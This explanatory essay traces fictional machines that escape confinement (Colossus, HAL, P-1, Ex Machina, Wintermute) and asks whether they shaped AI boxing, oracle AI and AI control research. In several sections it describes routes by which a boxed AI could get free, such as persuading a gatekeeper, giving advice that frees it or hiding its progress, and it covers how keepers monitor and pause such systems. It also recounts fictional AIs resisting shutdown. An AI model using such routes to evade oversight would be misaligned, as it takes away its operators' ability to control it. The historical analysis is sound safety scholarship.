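# Fictional machines escaping confinement as precursors of AI boxing and control

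## What is an AI box, and what kinds of story are about one?

An AI box is a computer system that lets the artificial intelligence inside it affect the world only through a few controlled channels. Developers would run the AI on sealed hardware, talk to it through one channel, and release it only once they believed it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the proposal in roughly these words in 2002, in the opening line of an imagined dialogue whose second speaker expects the plan to fail. By then novelists and film-makers had been telling stories for decades about computers that seize power, spread beyond their hardware or talk a keeper into freeing them. These stories are older than the technical proposals, but it is an open question whether researchers took anything from them, and whether what they took holds for real machines.

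### The box and the words around it

LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* describes a computer that holds an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI able to take on the full range of intellectual tasks that people can), and has no contact with the world except limited communication with a human liaison. This liaison is usually called the gatekeeper and has the power to release the AI. In Yudkowsky's version, the gatekeeper has both the right and the physical ability to open the box. He remarks that if security were lax, an AI might instead persuade a night janitor with a cellphone, who would have the ability but not the right, so a real installation would have to guard against that too.

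Confinement, the wider term, means keeping a program or an AI from affecting anything outside a set boundary. Some authors call the same thing "containment" or "boxing". The methods listed on the LessWrong Wiki include isolating the machine physically, giving it no control over any machinery, restricting what passes between it and people, and resetting its memory at intervals. Another is to put a virtual world between the AI and the real one, in the hope that hostile intentions will show there first. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats confinement as a matter of degree, grading systems as light, medium or heavy by how many layers of protection they use. The layers overlap so that the system still holds if one has a flaw, since an AGI might discover security holes that nobody knew about.

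Much of the debate concerns a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky's doubtful speaker grants that a box might hold a machine less intelligent than a human being and disputes only that it would hold a much more intelligent one. The debate also often concerns oracles, AIs built only to answer questions, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies* (2013) combines the two ideas by describing oracles as "confined AIs that can only answer questions". An oracle need not be boxed, however, because "oracle" refers to the AI's job and "box" to its surroundings. Developers could run a question-answering machine on a computer with an open internet connection, and they could box an AI that designs aircraft. An agent is an AI system that goes beyond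 producing answers and takes actions in pursuit of a task, usually with software tools. It is the hardest kind to box because people want it to act on things outside the box.

Boxing is one form of capability control, which means limiting what an AI can do. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. The philosopher Bostrom discussed both approaches in *Superintelligence* (2014), though he wrote "motivation selection" roughly where most researchers now write "alignment". As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises, he began with what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a sponsor who hires people to build something has to get them to follow the sponsor's wishes and not their own. The developers of an AI face the same problem with the machine. They cannot solve it by watching how the machine behaves, because a machine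 with bad aims could have good reason to behave well under observation. The remaining options are to limit its powers or shape its aims. The EA Forum's entry on capability control, which follows Bostrom, lists boxing alongside incentive methods (giving the AI reasons to behave well), stunting (limiting the AI's abilities or information) and tripwires (automatic tests that shut the AI down at a sign of trouble).

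The plain proposal implicitly depends on both approaches. Sealed hardware limits what the AI can do, but deciding whether to release it requires judging what it will do once free. The box adds little to that judgement beyond time and a chance to ask questions.

Confinement also makes an AI less useful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that developers could make an AI safe but useless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. People want the AI to cure cancer or invent new technology, and each such result gives it a way to affect the world. Suppose the AI may speak only to one person, Alice. If she follows its advice to build things that no human could have designed and that she does not fully understand, the AI is acting on the world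 through her. The argument is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. It has less force against short answers that people can verify by other means, which are the subject of much of the later work on oracles.

All of these measures are meant to prevent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report says that this is more likely if the systems are misaligned, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A breakout from a box is one way it could happen, and fiction depicts several others.

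### How the machines in stories get free

The pattern is older than computers. The genie does no harm until somebody opens the bottle, and the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water without knowing the word that stops it. Stories about thinking machines can be grouped fairly well by how the machine ends up free.

In some of these stories, people hand a machine power and cannot get it back. The American defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), and in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), controls nuclear missiles and uses them to dictate terms. Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1948) is a gentler version, in which robots with orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" end up running every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 already runs the spacecraft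 when two astronauts decide to shut down some of its functions. It casts one of them adrift and refuses to let the other back on board. In Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), the critic Bob Mondello recalls how much this shocked audiences, who knew film robots mainly as muscle following someone else's orders.

In other stories, the machine escapes with a person's help. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava, whose maker keeps her locked up, wins over a visitor.

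Other machines spread through a network. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) supplied the word "worm" for a program that does this, and two years later Thomas J. Ryan developed the idea in *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that follows telecommunications links from one mainframe to the next, takes over whatever machines it can, and learns from its failures. The university detects an early version and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers and makes the program better at avoiding notice. When it begins to spread in earnest, he sends a second program to kill it. The first program stops responding, and he considers the experiment over. Three years later it contacts him in fluent English from some 20,000 mainframes with a combined 5,800 megabytes of memory, less than an ordinary phone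 can store today. Kirkus Reviews (1977) noted how fast the program spreads, reaching 114 systems on the first day, and found the character of P-1 "outrageously fetching". A reviewer in the computer magazine *BYTE* complained in 1981 that Ryan expected far too much of IBM's machines of the 1970s.

By P-1's own account, the basic ideas of looking for more resources and avoiding detection were close enough to hunger and fear to get a mind started, and it became aware once it had enough storage. Burgess never gives the program a plan of conquest. P-1 tries to get into a secure facility rather than out of one. It chooses a government computer centre that can sustain itself for long periods, because it fears power failures and people and would be safest there. The centre's precautions keep P-1 from taking direct control, so it needs human help. Once it is inside, the walls protect it. When the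 military attacks, soldiers have to destroy the microwave antennas through which P-1 tries to leave, and then fight their way into an underground building that P-1 has mined. The explosion destroys everything there, but months later a terminal in Waterloo still responds to the program's name.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute starts out under restraint. Law and built-in locks keep it from growing, so it recruits human criminals to break the locks. It then merges with a second AI and spreads through the world's entire computer network, where it shows little interest in people.

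In the remaining stories, people build the machine, or wake it, by following instructions that they received or found. One example is *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the cosmologist Fred Hoyle and the writer and producer John Elliot. A new radio telescope in Britain picks up a signal from the Andromeda nebula that contains the design of an advanced computer, a program for it to run, and data for it to process. The government builds the computer at a military establishment in Scotland. Its output is largely more instructions, first for making living cells and later for a human embryo, which grows rapidly into a woman whom the staff name Andromeda. She designs missiles that can intercept foreign weapons over British airspace, then an enzyme that heals injured cells, and the government decides to make full use of her in defence and industry. John Fleming, the scientist who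 suspected the computer from early on, loses his access to it, but he eventually breaks into the computer room and destroys the machine with an axe.

The computer in Hoyle's serial kills one of the staff with an electric shock, but its reach beyond the base depends on people who carry out its designs because the designs work. Alice is in the same position as these people in the example from *If Anyone Builds It*, though the resemblance is not evidence that one came from the other. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the instructions are in an ancient archive, and the people exploring it follow them and wake something hostile.

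These routes overlap. P-1 spreads by itself but still needs Burgess, while Wintermute spreads only after people have freed it. For comparison with technical work, it matters more whether the machine starts out confined. Ava and Wintermute start under deliberate restraint. Colossus starts with control of missiles and HAL with control of a spaceship, and Burgess designs his program to travel. The guards and secrecy at the Scottish base are there to keep rivals away from the computer, and the government is eager to use whatever the machine produces. Stories in which the machine starts unconfined may give readers reasons to want a box, but they don't test whether a box would hold, because nobody in them has tried to build one.

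### The dates

*A for Andromeda* was broadcast in 1961, four years before the mathematician I. J. Good published his speculations about an "ultraintelligent machine", and *Colossus* appeared in 1966. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop an ordinary program from leaking its users' data. The novelist Vinge argued in 1993 that confining a much faster mind is impractical. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky ran the first AI-box experiments, playing the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published their paper on oracle AI in 2012.

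AI control, a field of research that emerged in the 2020s, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their operators. *If Anyone Builds It* now calls the idea that companies might keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", since companies connect their systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to e-mail and calendars. That is a fair description of the sealed machine with a single terminal, but less fair to confinement in general, parts of which survive in the newer approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still includes sandboxing, which means running an AI in a restricted software environment, among its defences against a misaligned system. But its guiding comparison is with an untrusted insider, someone who already works inside the organisation. The operators limit such an AI's access to what its task requires,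 and they log and audit what it does. An automatic monitor that takes little compute reads its output and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor.

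## Did researchers take the idea of confining a machine from fiction?

The strongest evidence that a researcher drew on fiction is a citation of a story in a paper, essay or message. Even then, the story may not be the source of the idea, because people often cite stories to illustrate something they already believed. The evidence is weaker if the researcher wrote such stories or had certainly read them but left nothing that ties them to the technical idea. The weakest evidence is a resemblance between a story and a later proposal that no document connects. Two people can independently think of locking up a powerful machine, so the resemblance proves little. Researchers also influenced fiction. I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who both wrote about science fiction, advised Kubrick on *2001*.

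Some sources of the idea lie outside fiction. Lampson's confinement problem of 1973 came from computers that many customers shared. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called confinement impractical in response to the engineer Eric Drexler and his non-fiction book *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. This proposal is close to the AI box, and Vinge does not trace it to any story.

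The idea of restraining a machine goes back at least to 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a warning from that year in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". The astronauts in *2001* try something similar with HAL, which Wilks calls the most famous case in fiction, but the film came out 17 years after Turing's warning. Turing did refer to an earlier novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time. He said that people would at some stage have to expect machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). This is an early citation of fiction for the fear that machines will take over, but it isn't evidence that the idea of confinement came from the novel, because the people in it destroy their machines.

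### Good's remark about science fiction

Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker in the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some bibliographies date to 1965 and others to 1966, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good (1966) writes, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." He adds that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

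The remark is genuine and comes directly after the condition about docility. It is a loose citation, because Good credits a whole genre with making the point but doesn't say he learned it there. It is also unclear which point he means, since the previous sentence covers both the last invention and the need to control it.

Good's next sentence mentions a story, without giving its title, in which a machine refuses to design a better one. He had already published the same idea, without mentioning a story, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He may have had the story in mind in 1962 and left it out, or come across it later and recognised his own idea.

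Good may have drawn on fiction, but probably not for the idea of confinement, since he proposed no restriction on what the machine could say or touch. His condition that the machine be docile concerns how it is disposed to behave, so it is closer to alignment than to capability control. He expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. He did call such machines "oracles" in the 1962 essay, and said that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

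In the same essay, Good imagines that America and Russia build the first two machines, which meet by satellite link and decide to join into one. He calls this a possible route to world government. *Colossus*, published four years later, has a strikingly similar plot in which the American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and the pair take charge of the world. Jones might have read Good, or the Cold War might have suggested the same plot to both men. No document shows which. Because the essay came first, any influence went from it to the novel, and *Colossus* can't be one of the stories behind Good's remark. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the passage, quotes the paper's note that Good gave the underlying talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He could have seen *A for Andromeda*,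 but nothing shows that he did.

Many readers know Good's argument from Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes the paragraph as far as the words "under control" and then, after an ellipsis, resumes with Good's forecast that someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The ellipsis omits Good's remark about science fiction. Vinge probably just wanted to get from Good's argument to Good's date. He was a novelist addressing a symposium sponsored by a NASA laboratory, but he is unlikely to have cut the remark to avoid mentioning fiction, since he discusses it elsewhere in the essay. Vinge says that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete impact of the coming change, and ten of the 18 entries in his list of other sources are works of fiction. They include Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a story about robots with built-in laws, and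 two of Vinge's own stories.

Still, readers who encounter the argument through Vinge will not learn that Good connected it with fiction. A Gizmodo article also omits the connection, which is more surprising because its author complains that people who quote the paragraph leave out the condition about docility. The author restores the missing words and describes them as the end of the paragraph, but two sentences about science fiction follow them.

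### Vinge's stories and Minsky's afterword

Vinge had a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for 30 years. In *True Risks?*, an essay on early fiction about computer networks, the historian Janet Abbate traces how readers used his best-known novella, *True Names* (1981). In the novella, expert users connect their brains to a worldwide network, where they appear to one another as witches and warlocks and hide their legal identities from the government. Federal agents identify one of them, known online as Mr. Slippery, and force him to help catch a newcomer called the Mailman, who may be trying to take over the world. He and an ally, Erythrina, defeat the Mailman by merging their minds with much of the world's computing power. They then discover that the Mailman was a program from a military project, designed to live inside larger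 systems and grow slowly in power and awareness.

In the novella, a shortage of computing power slows the Mailman's growth, but nobody has boxed it. Vinge knew which tradition he was working in. One of his characters calls the Mailman "the greatest cliché of the Computer Age" and adds that the managers of the military project had noticed the likeness to Frankenstein.

Several readers of *True Names* described its influence on them. Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer, who designed Habitat, an early online world of 1985, named it as an inspiration and put Vinge's portrait on the game's currency. Mark Pesce, who helped create a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, wrote that he was among those who had devoted their careers to realising Vinge's vision. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, said that ideas from the book and from cryptography led him to write *The Crypto Anarchist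 Manifesto* in 1988. These are high-quality citations because the readers say what they took from the book. They mention the network as a place where people meet and the value of keeping one's name secret, but none mentions a way to confine an AI.

Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read the novella with AI in mind. According to Abbate, he gave a speech about it at a science-fiction awards banquet and was then invited to write an afterword for a new edition. She dates the afterword to 1983, but the online texts are dated 1 October 1984, and the copyright page of Vinge's *True Names* (1984) is consistent with that date.

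In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) expected people to stop writing step-by-step instructions and instead tell computers what they wanted, leaving large programs to work out the means. He warned that people who let a servant choose the means may find out too late that the servant misunderstood the goal, as happens in the tales of Faust and the sorcerer's apprentice. People also deceive themselves about how clear their wishes are. Minsky saw the "ultimate risk" in building programs that pursue goals and keep making themselves more powerful. "The slightest accident of careless design" would then be enough for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

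Four stories illustrate this last risk. The robots in *With Folded Hands*, the story from which Williamson developed *The Humanoids*, protect people from themselves. Colossus sets out to save people from an enemy they had not suspected. HAL decides that the crew cannot properly appreciate the mission, and the Mailman has ambitions of its own. Minsky's "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue (1984) lists the same four stories, though its wording differs and it gets Jones's initials wrong.

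This is the clearest citation by a leading AI researcher of the kind of story this report covers. By 1984, one of the founders of the field was sorting fictional machines by what had gone wrong with their goals, but this does not show that the stories gave him the worry. His argument about delegation works without them, and he uses each story as an example of a step he has already taken. He traces the danger to careless design, so his argument suggests more careful design as the remedy, and he does not propose confining the machines.

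Researchers do fail to control a machine in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the opening pages, human researchers follow an ancient archive's instructions and believe they have the process under control. The mind they have woken hides its progress, and it is nearly ready to spread by the time some of them understand what it is. They try to flee, but only one ship gets away. The narrator notes how long each hour has become for a mind growing that fast.

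Vinge published this scene the year before he told the NASA symposium that nobody could expect to confine a much faster mind. He obviously knew the scene, but his essay for the symposium doesn't cite the novel, although it does cite *True Names* and a story he published in 1966. The novel and the essay may both have come from the same years of thinking. In that case, the novel can't be called the source of the argument, and a reader who finds the scene persuasive has no independent support for the essay.

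### A role-playing game in 2002

The published rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments mention an AI "decoded from an interstellar signal". The computer in *A for Andromeda* has the same origin, but astronomers who listen for signals from other civilisations have also discussed the possibility, so the resemblance does not show that the phrase came from fiction.

The mailing-list discussion around the experiments gives better evidence. On 8 July 2002, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on oracle AI ten years later, suggested running the experiment as a role-playing scenario. Sandberg (2002) proposed a committee of gatekeepers instead of one, and a setting that would give players stronger reasons to keep the AI in. The person playing the AI would communicate through a computer link while the others sat together in a room. He thought his gaming group might make it too easy for the AI, because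 at their last session they had accepted an offer from a posthuman (a being far beyond human abilities) with a bad reputation.

Yudkowsky replied about two hours later that he would like to see the results, so long as Sandberg labelled them as role-playing. He wrote that players of a game want both sides to have a fair chance of winning, whereas an experiment could fairly show that the AI had no chance. This preference for an even contest also biases novels, because an author who needs the contest to be exciting will give the prisoner a way out, whether or not a real prisoner would have one.

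The next day, Sandberg disagreed about the need for a contest. He wrote that experienced players do not need winners and losers, and that the purpose would be to understand what happens when the two sides meet. The game needed limits to serve that purpose. A player could not simply announce that the AI had used vibrations in its voice to fire the right neurons in a keeper's brain. The AI could only exchange information, through a channel of limited capacity. It might offer the people outside a piece of code and suggest that they run it, but it could not run the code itself or stop them from examining it for years first. The posthuman in his own game had no such restrictions, which made it "deliciously frightening to the players" but not very useful for planning.

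The exchange puts Sandberg firmly in the grade of acquaintance, because he made up stories about superhuman beings for his friends and used them to think about confinement. It does not show that the paper on oracles grew out of a game. By 2002, his test for whether a made-up scenario was informative was whether its author had to respect stated limits.

### The worm and *WarGames*

In at least two well-documented cases, a story about runaway programs or vulnerable machines affected real work in computing. These cases show what evidence of borrowing from fiction can look like.

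At the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote programs that could use spare machines on a local network of more than 100 personal computers, most of them idle at night. Their paper *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) begins with a passage from Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* where a character describes a "tapeworm" program that breeds by itself and that nobody can kill. They call the idea disturbing and quite beyond what anyone could then build, but they find the basic model, a program that moves between machines and copies itself when necessary, very provocative. They credit the film *The Blob* (1958) for an earlier version, a program that would expand across a building's computers at night and shrink back when people returned.

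Each segment of their worm ran on a different computer and regularly exchanged reports with the others. If one stopped reporting, the others assigned one machine to find an idle computer and copy the program to it. The worm could not take over a computer that was in use. It checked whether a machine was idle and then sent it a request to restart from the network. The designers left out any code for writing to the local disks so that colleagues could trust the worm.

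One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines that appeared to have crashed. When they restarted one, the worm took it over again and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, and the researchers wrote that one began to imagine workers chasing the worm around the building, as in Brunner's novel. But they had built in an emergency stop, a network message that told every segment to halt. They sent it and the worm stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines. They later added a separate program, the "worm watcher", which could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past set limits. After the test period their worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month.

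This citation meets the highest standard because the paper names the story and credits it with both a model of computation and the model's name. The origin of the emergency stop is less clear. Shoch and Hupp say they added it because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about a runaway, and they open the same part of the paper with Brunner's characters failing to stop their worm, but they never say that the novel prompted the precaution. Unlike the fictional worm, the Xerox worm had no way to resist the stop message. Newspaper coverage was closer to the fiction. A 1981 report in The Christian Science Monitor, *The worm that invades computers*, introduced the work through a fictional scenario of social collapse and told readers that the worm destroyed whatever programs the other computers were running, whereas the published paper describes a program that looked for idle machines.

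The second case is the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into the computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and starts what he takes to be a game. The machine then nearly launches a real war. TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* reports that President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports that Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to Kaplan (2016), the question set off a series of memos and studies, and 15 months later Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145*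 (2016) quotes its aim as protecting "the government's telecommunications and automated information systems".

Several outlets repeat the story, but they mostly depend on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so they add little evidence. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* is more useful because it draws on the film's writers and on people who were with Reagan when he watched it. The sequence of question, answer and directive seems well supported, but the government might have issued a similar directive without the film, since the problem Vessey reported already existed.

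The film's premise came partly from an expert. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that a network is only as secure as its least secure part. BRG's *Nervous System* recounts that when the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him about their plot, he assured them that the risks were very real. Ware's warning thus reached the president through a film, some 16 years after he first gave it. The directive dealt with the danger Ware had described, people breaking into computers, but did not obviously address the film's other danger, a machine that runs a war on its own.

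### What researchers read

These cases are known because someone left a written record. Researchers rarely list the novels they have read, so scholars have tried to find out by other means.

*What AI researchers read* reports interviews with 20 practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about the books they read for pleasure. The interviews suggested six areas in which literature matters to the field: choosing research topics, choosing a career, forming communities, communicating with the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together. The first and last of these are the most likely ways for a story about a confined machine to influence a technical proposal. But this was a small pilot study in one country, and it relied on what people remembered and were willing to credit. It was not about confinement, and it did not measure how much literature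 influenced the field.

Archival research is another method, and it doesn't rely on researchers' memories. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Wiscomb points out that most literary scholars who write about AI have studied how fiction portrays it or the texts that machines produce, and have paid less attention to what the scientists read. Similar work on the people who first proposed boxes and oracles could show that some of those who knew the stories were influenced by them, or that the stories had little to do with their proposals.

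Abbate finds that early fiction about networks influenced computer science by creating excitement and a sense of purpose, suggesting new topics, and supplying shared words and metaphors. Brunner's "worm" did all three for Shoch and Hupp. The evidence of influence on the AI box is weaker. Several people who wrote about controlling superhuman machines knew the stories well and referred to them, but no document found so far shows that anyone took the proposal to confine an AI from a particular story.

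### Whether a story can count as evidence

Even if a researcher had taken the idea of the box from a novel, that would not settle whether a box works. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky criticized what he called the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people would ask whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the events in those films had happened, but he argued that they treated them somewhat like historical cases that a discussion of AI should start from.

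He first argues that a forecaster who is unsure of the future should spread belief over many possibilities, but a storyteller has to pick one course of events. The storyteller chooses it for what makes a good story and fills it with detail. Detail makes a scenario feel more believable, although each added detail lowers the probability that the whole scenario will come true. "The AI escapes" is always at least as probable as "the AI escapes by charming a lonely visitor", but the longer version is easier to picture.

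Psychologists have found that people who start from an arbitrary number tend to adjust too little away from it, even when they know it is arbitrary. Yudkowsky thought that films affect their audiences in the same way. In his view, someone who insists that real AI will be nothing like the Terminator is still starting from the Terminator, and may never consider possibilities that no film-maker found useful.

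Machines in fiction escape far more often than they stay confined, because a box that holds gives an author very little plot. They would do so even if real boxes were perfectly reliable, so the number of fictional escapes is not evidence of how likely a real one is. The same is true of how they escape. In *Ex Machina*, Ava wins over a visitor instead of exploiting a flaw in a chip because a film needs characters who talk to each other.

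However, the argument concerns only what a story can prove, and people can use a story without treating it as proof. Reagan asked whether the plot of *WarGames* could happen, and Vessey looked into it. Shoch and Hupp took a model from a novel and learned how it behaved by building it. In both cases, people got a question from a story and answered it with other evidence. Yudkowsky's essay gives no reason to object to that, but it does warn that stories supply a lopsided selection of questions, so people need to look for others as well.

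The argument also doesn't support dismissing a danger because it sounds like science fiction. Appearing in a novel makes an idea neither more nor less likely to be true. Good's reasoning rests on the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity in which a machine could surpass people, and novelists' use of that claim doesn't change how strong it is.

Stories and thought experiments also overlap. To argue against confinement, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. This is a very short piece of fiction, but unlike the opening of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, it makes few assumptions and states them openly. A reader can make the prisoner only ten times faster, or cut off more of the data that reaches the house, and ask whether the escape still seems certain.

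## Can people confine a mind that thinks faster than they do?

Vinge's image of the reader locked up at home was his reply to Drexler's plan for confining superhuman machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for the NASA symposium, Vinge reports that Drexler agreed that such machines threatened the human status quo, and proposed restraining them with rules or physical confinement. Vinge describes this proposal as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and answers that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

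### Drexler's sealed laboratory

Vinge cites *Engines of Creation* for Drexler's view but gives no page number. Much of the book is about assemblers, molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. Some could copy themselves, and Drexler feared that these replicators might escape or that someone might steal and abuse them. The passage that best fits Vinge's summary is a plan for a sealed assembler laboratory, which would confine machinery rather than a mind.

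The laboratory is a computer accessory about the size of a thumb. Its central work space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Drexler surrounds this space with sensors, a demolition charge, insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. If anything breaks through from either side, the charge burns the contents at a temperature no material could survive. Wires run through the layers so a user can direct the work and see the results. Drexler designed the system "to let out information, but not dangerous replicators". People could invent whatever they liked inside the laboratory. After a public review of an invention's safety, they could program restricted assemblers outside to make it.

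Vinge describes this arrangement, in which people confine something first and examine it afterwards. It makes sense for molecules, which can't control what researchers learn about them. But a confined mind composes its own output, and Vinge's prisoner uses the information it gives its keepers to escape.

Drexler's chapter on strategy discusses AI alongside nanotechnology but proposes no sealed laboratory for AI. In the previous chapter, he notes that institutions keep other institutions in check, and takes this as a sign that "AI systems can control AI systems". He also doubts that walls can be a permanent defence, writing that a wall might stop small replicators but no fixed wall would stop organised malice on a large scale. He means walls that keep dangers out, though an intelligent opponent will look for weak points from either side. Vinge may have had another passage in mind or known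 Drexler's opinion from elsewhere, but judging by these two chapters, they disagreed less than Vinge's reply suggests.

Drexler and Vinge both imagine a millionfold speed advantage over humans. Drexler gives it to automated engineering systems. If the leading democracies ran them for a year, they could put a million years' worth of engineering into their defences. He treats speed as an advantage to whoever owns the machine, apparently because he pictures a tool with no aims of its own. Vinge gives the speed to a prisoner who wants to leave. A million is a natural round number, and there is no evidence that Vinge took it from Drexler.

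### A million to one

Vinge's prisoner has limited access to data and "a period of years" to work out an escape. If the masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them, so a prisoner who needs five years would be ready in under three minutes of their time.

The more recent *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that machine superintelligences would probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. That minimum would reduce the 114 years to about 14 months.

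| Time outside | Ten times faster | 10,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| One hour | 10 hours | 14 months | 114 years |
| One day | 10 days | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| Three weeks | 30 weeks | 575 years | 57,500 years |

The same ratio makes the outside world extremely slow for Vinge's prisoner, who has plenty of time to think but receives very little new information. If a keeper takes two minutes to read a page and half a minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits nearly five years. A laboratory test that takes a day outside takes about 2,700 years inside. A data line that carries a million bits a second delivers one bit for each second the prisoner experiences.

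The two versions of Vinge's essay describe the prisoner's escape differently. In the symposium text, the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". The revised text says only that the prisoner could find "a way to escape". In the first version, the masters free the prisoner unintentionally by following the advice, so they could prevent this kind of escape by ignoring it. The second version covers every possible route, including a flaw in the building, but gives no reason to think that any of them is open. Vinge may have just wanted a shorter passage, since the revision also leaves out the comparison with Good's machine and a mention of Asimov's laws of robotics.

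### A faster mind and a different mind

Vinge uses the term "weakly superhuman" for a mind like the prisoner's, which is equal to a human mind but runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He finds it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but later in the symposium text he suggests that it would probably have very competent components, communicate far faster than speech, and be able to copy and merge parts of itself.

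He says in the symposium text that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, and changes "most" to "many" in the revision. He does not explain why speculation favors the weak kind, but his own difficulty suggests that it is because having more time is easier to imagine than having thoughts no human could have.

Vinge considered the strong kind a better guide to the future, yet his argument against confinement uses the weak kind. This is reasonable if he means that a more capable prisoner can surely escape if a merely faster one can. But his example of the dog counts against the claim that a merely faster prisoner can escape. A dog behind a door with a combination lock will not get out by thinking for a thousand years, because it cannot grasp the idea of a combination. Whether a fast human mind gets out likewise depends on whether human thought can find an escape at all.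 Human prisoners do escape, but often by watching the guards, testing the doors and getting help, all of which happens at the guards' speed.

Vinge also expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which at his ratio is tens of thousands of years for the mind. Elsewhere in the symposium text, he writes that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, an age the confined mind would reach within days of outside time. Neither limit protects its keepers if it needs only five years of its own time to escape.

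### What the keepers can do

The keepers of a machine can pause it, which a jailer cannot do to a human prisoner. The machine cannot act during a pause and would not experience one. Suppose it thinks a million times faster than its keepers, and they run it for one second a day. Averaged over the day, it is then only about 12 times faster than they are. If they run it for 0.0864 seconds a day, its average speed is the same as theirs.

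The keepers have to schedule these pauses in advance, because if they wait for a sign of trouble and take one second to reach the switch, the prisoner has another 11.6 days to finish what it was doing. Even alert guards are therefore a poor defence against a very fast machine.

Reading what the machine produces is also difficult. If it thinks a million times faster than a person and writes a thousand words for each day of its own time, it produces about 42 million words in an hour. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost a year to read them. The keepers could accept a single page and discard the rest, but they would still have to check that page. Some results are easy to check however long they took to produce. A computer can confirm the product of two large numbers in moments, and an ordinary program can check a formal proof line by line. But the effects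 of a new drug may show up only after people have taken it.

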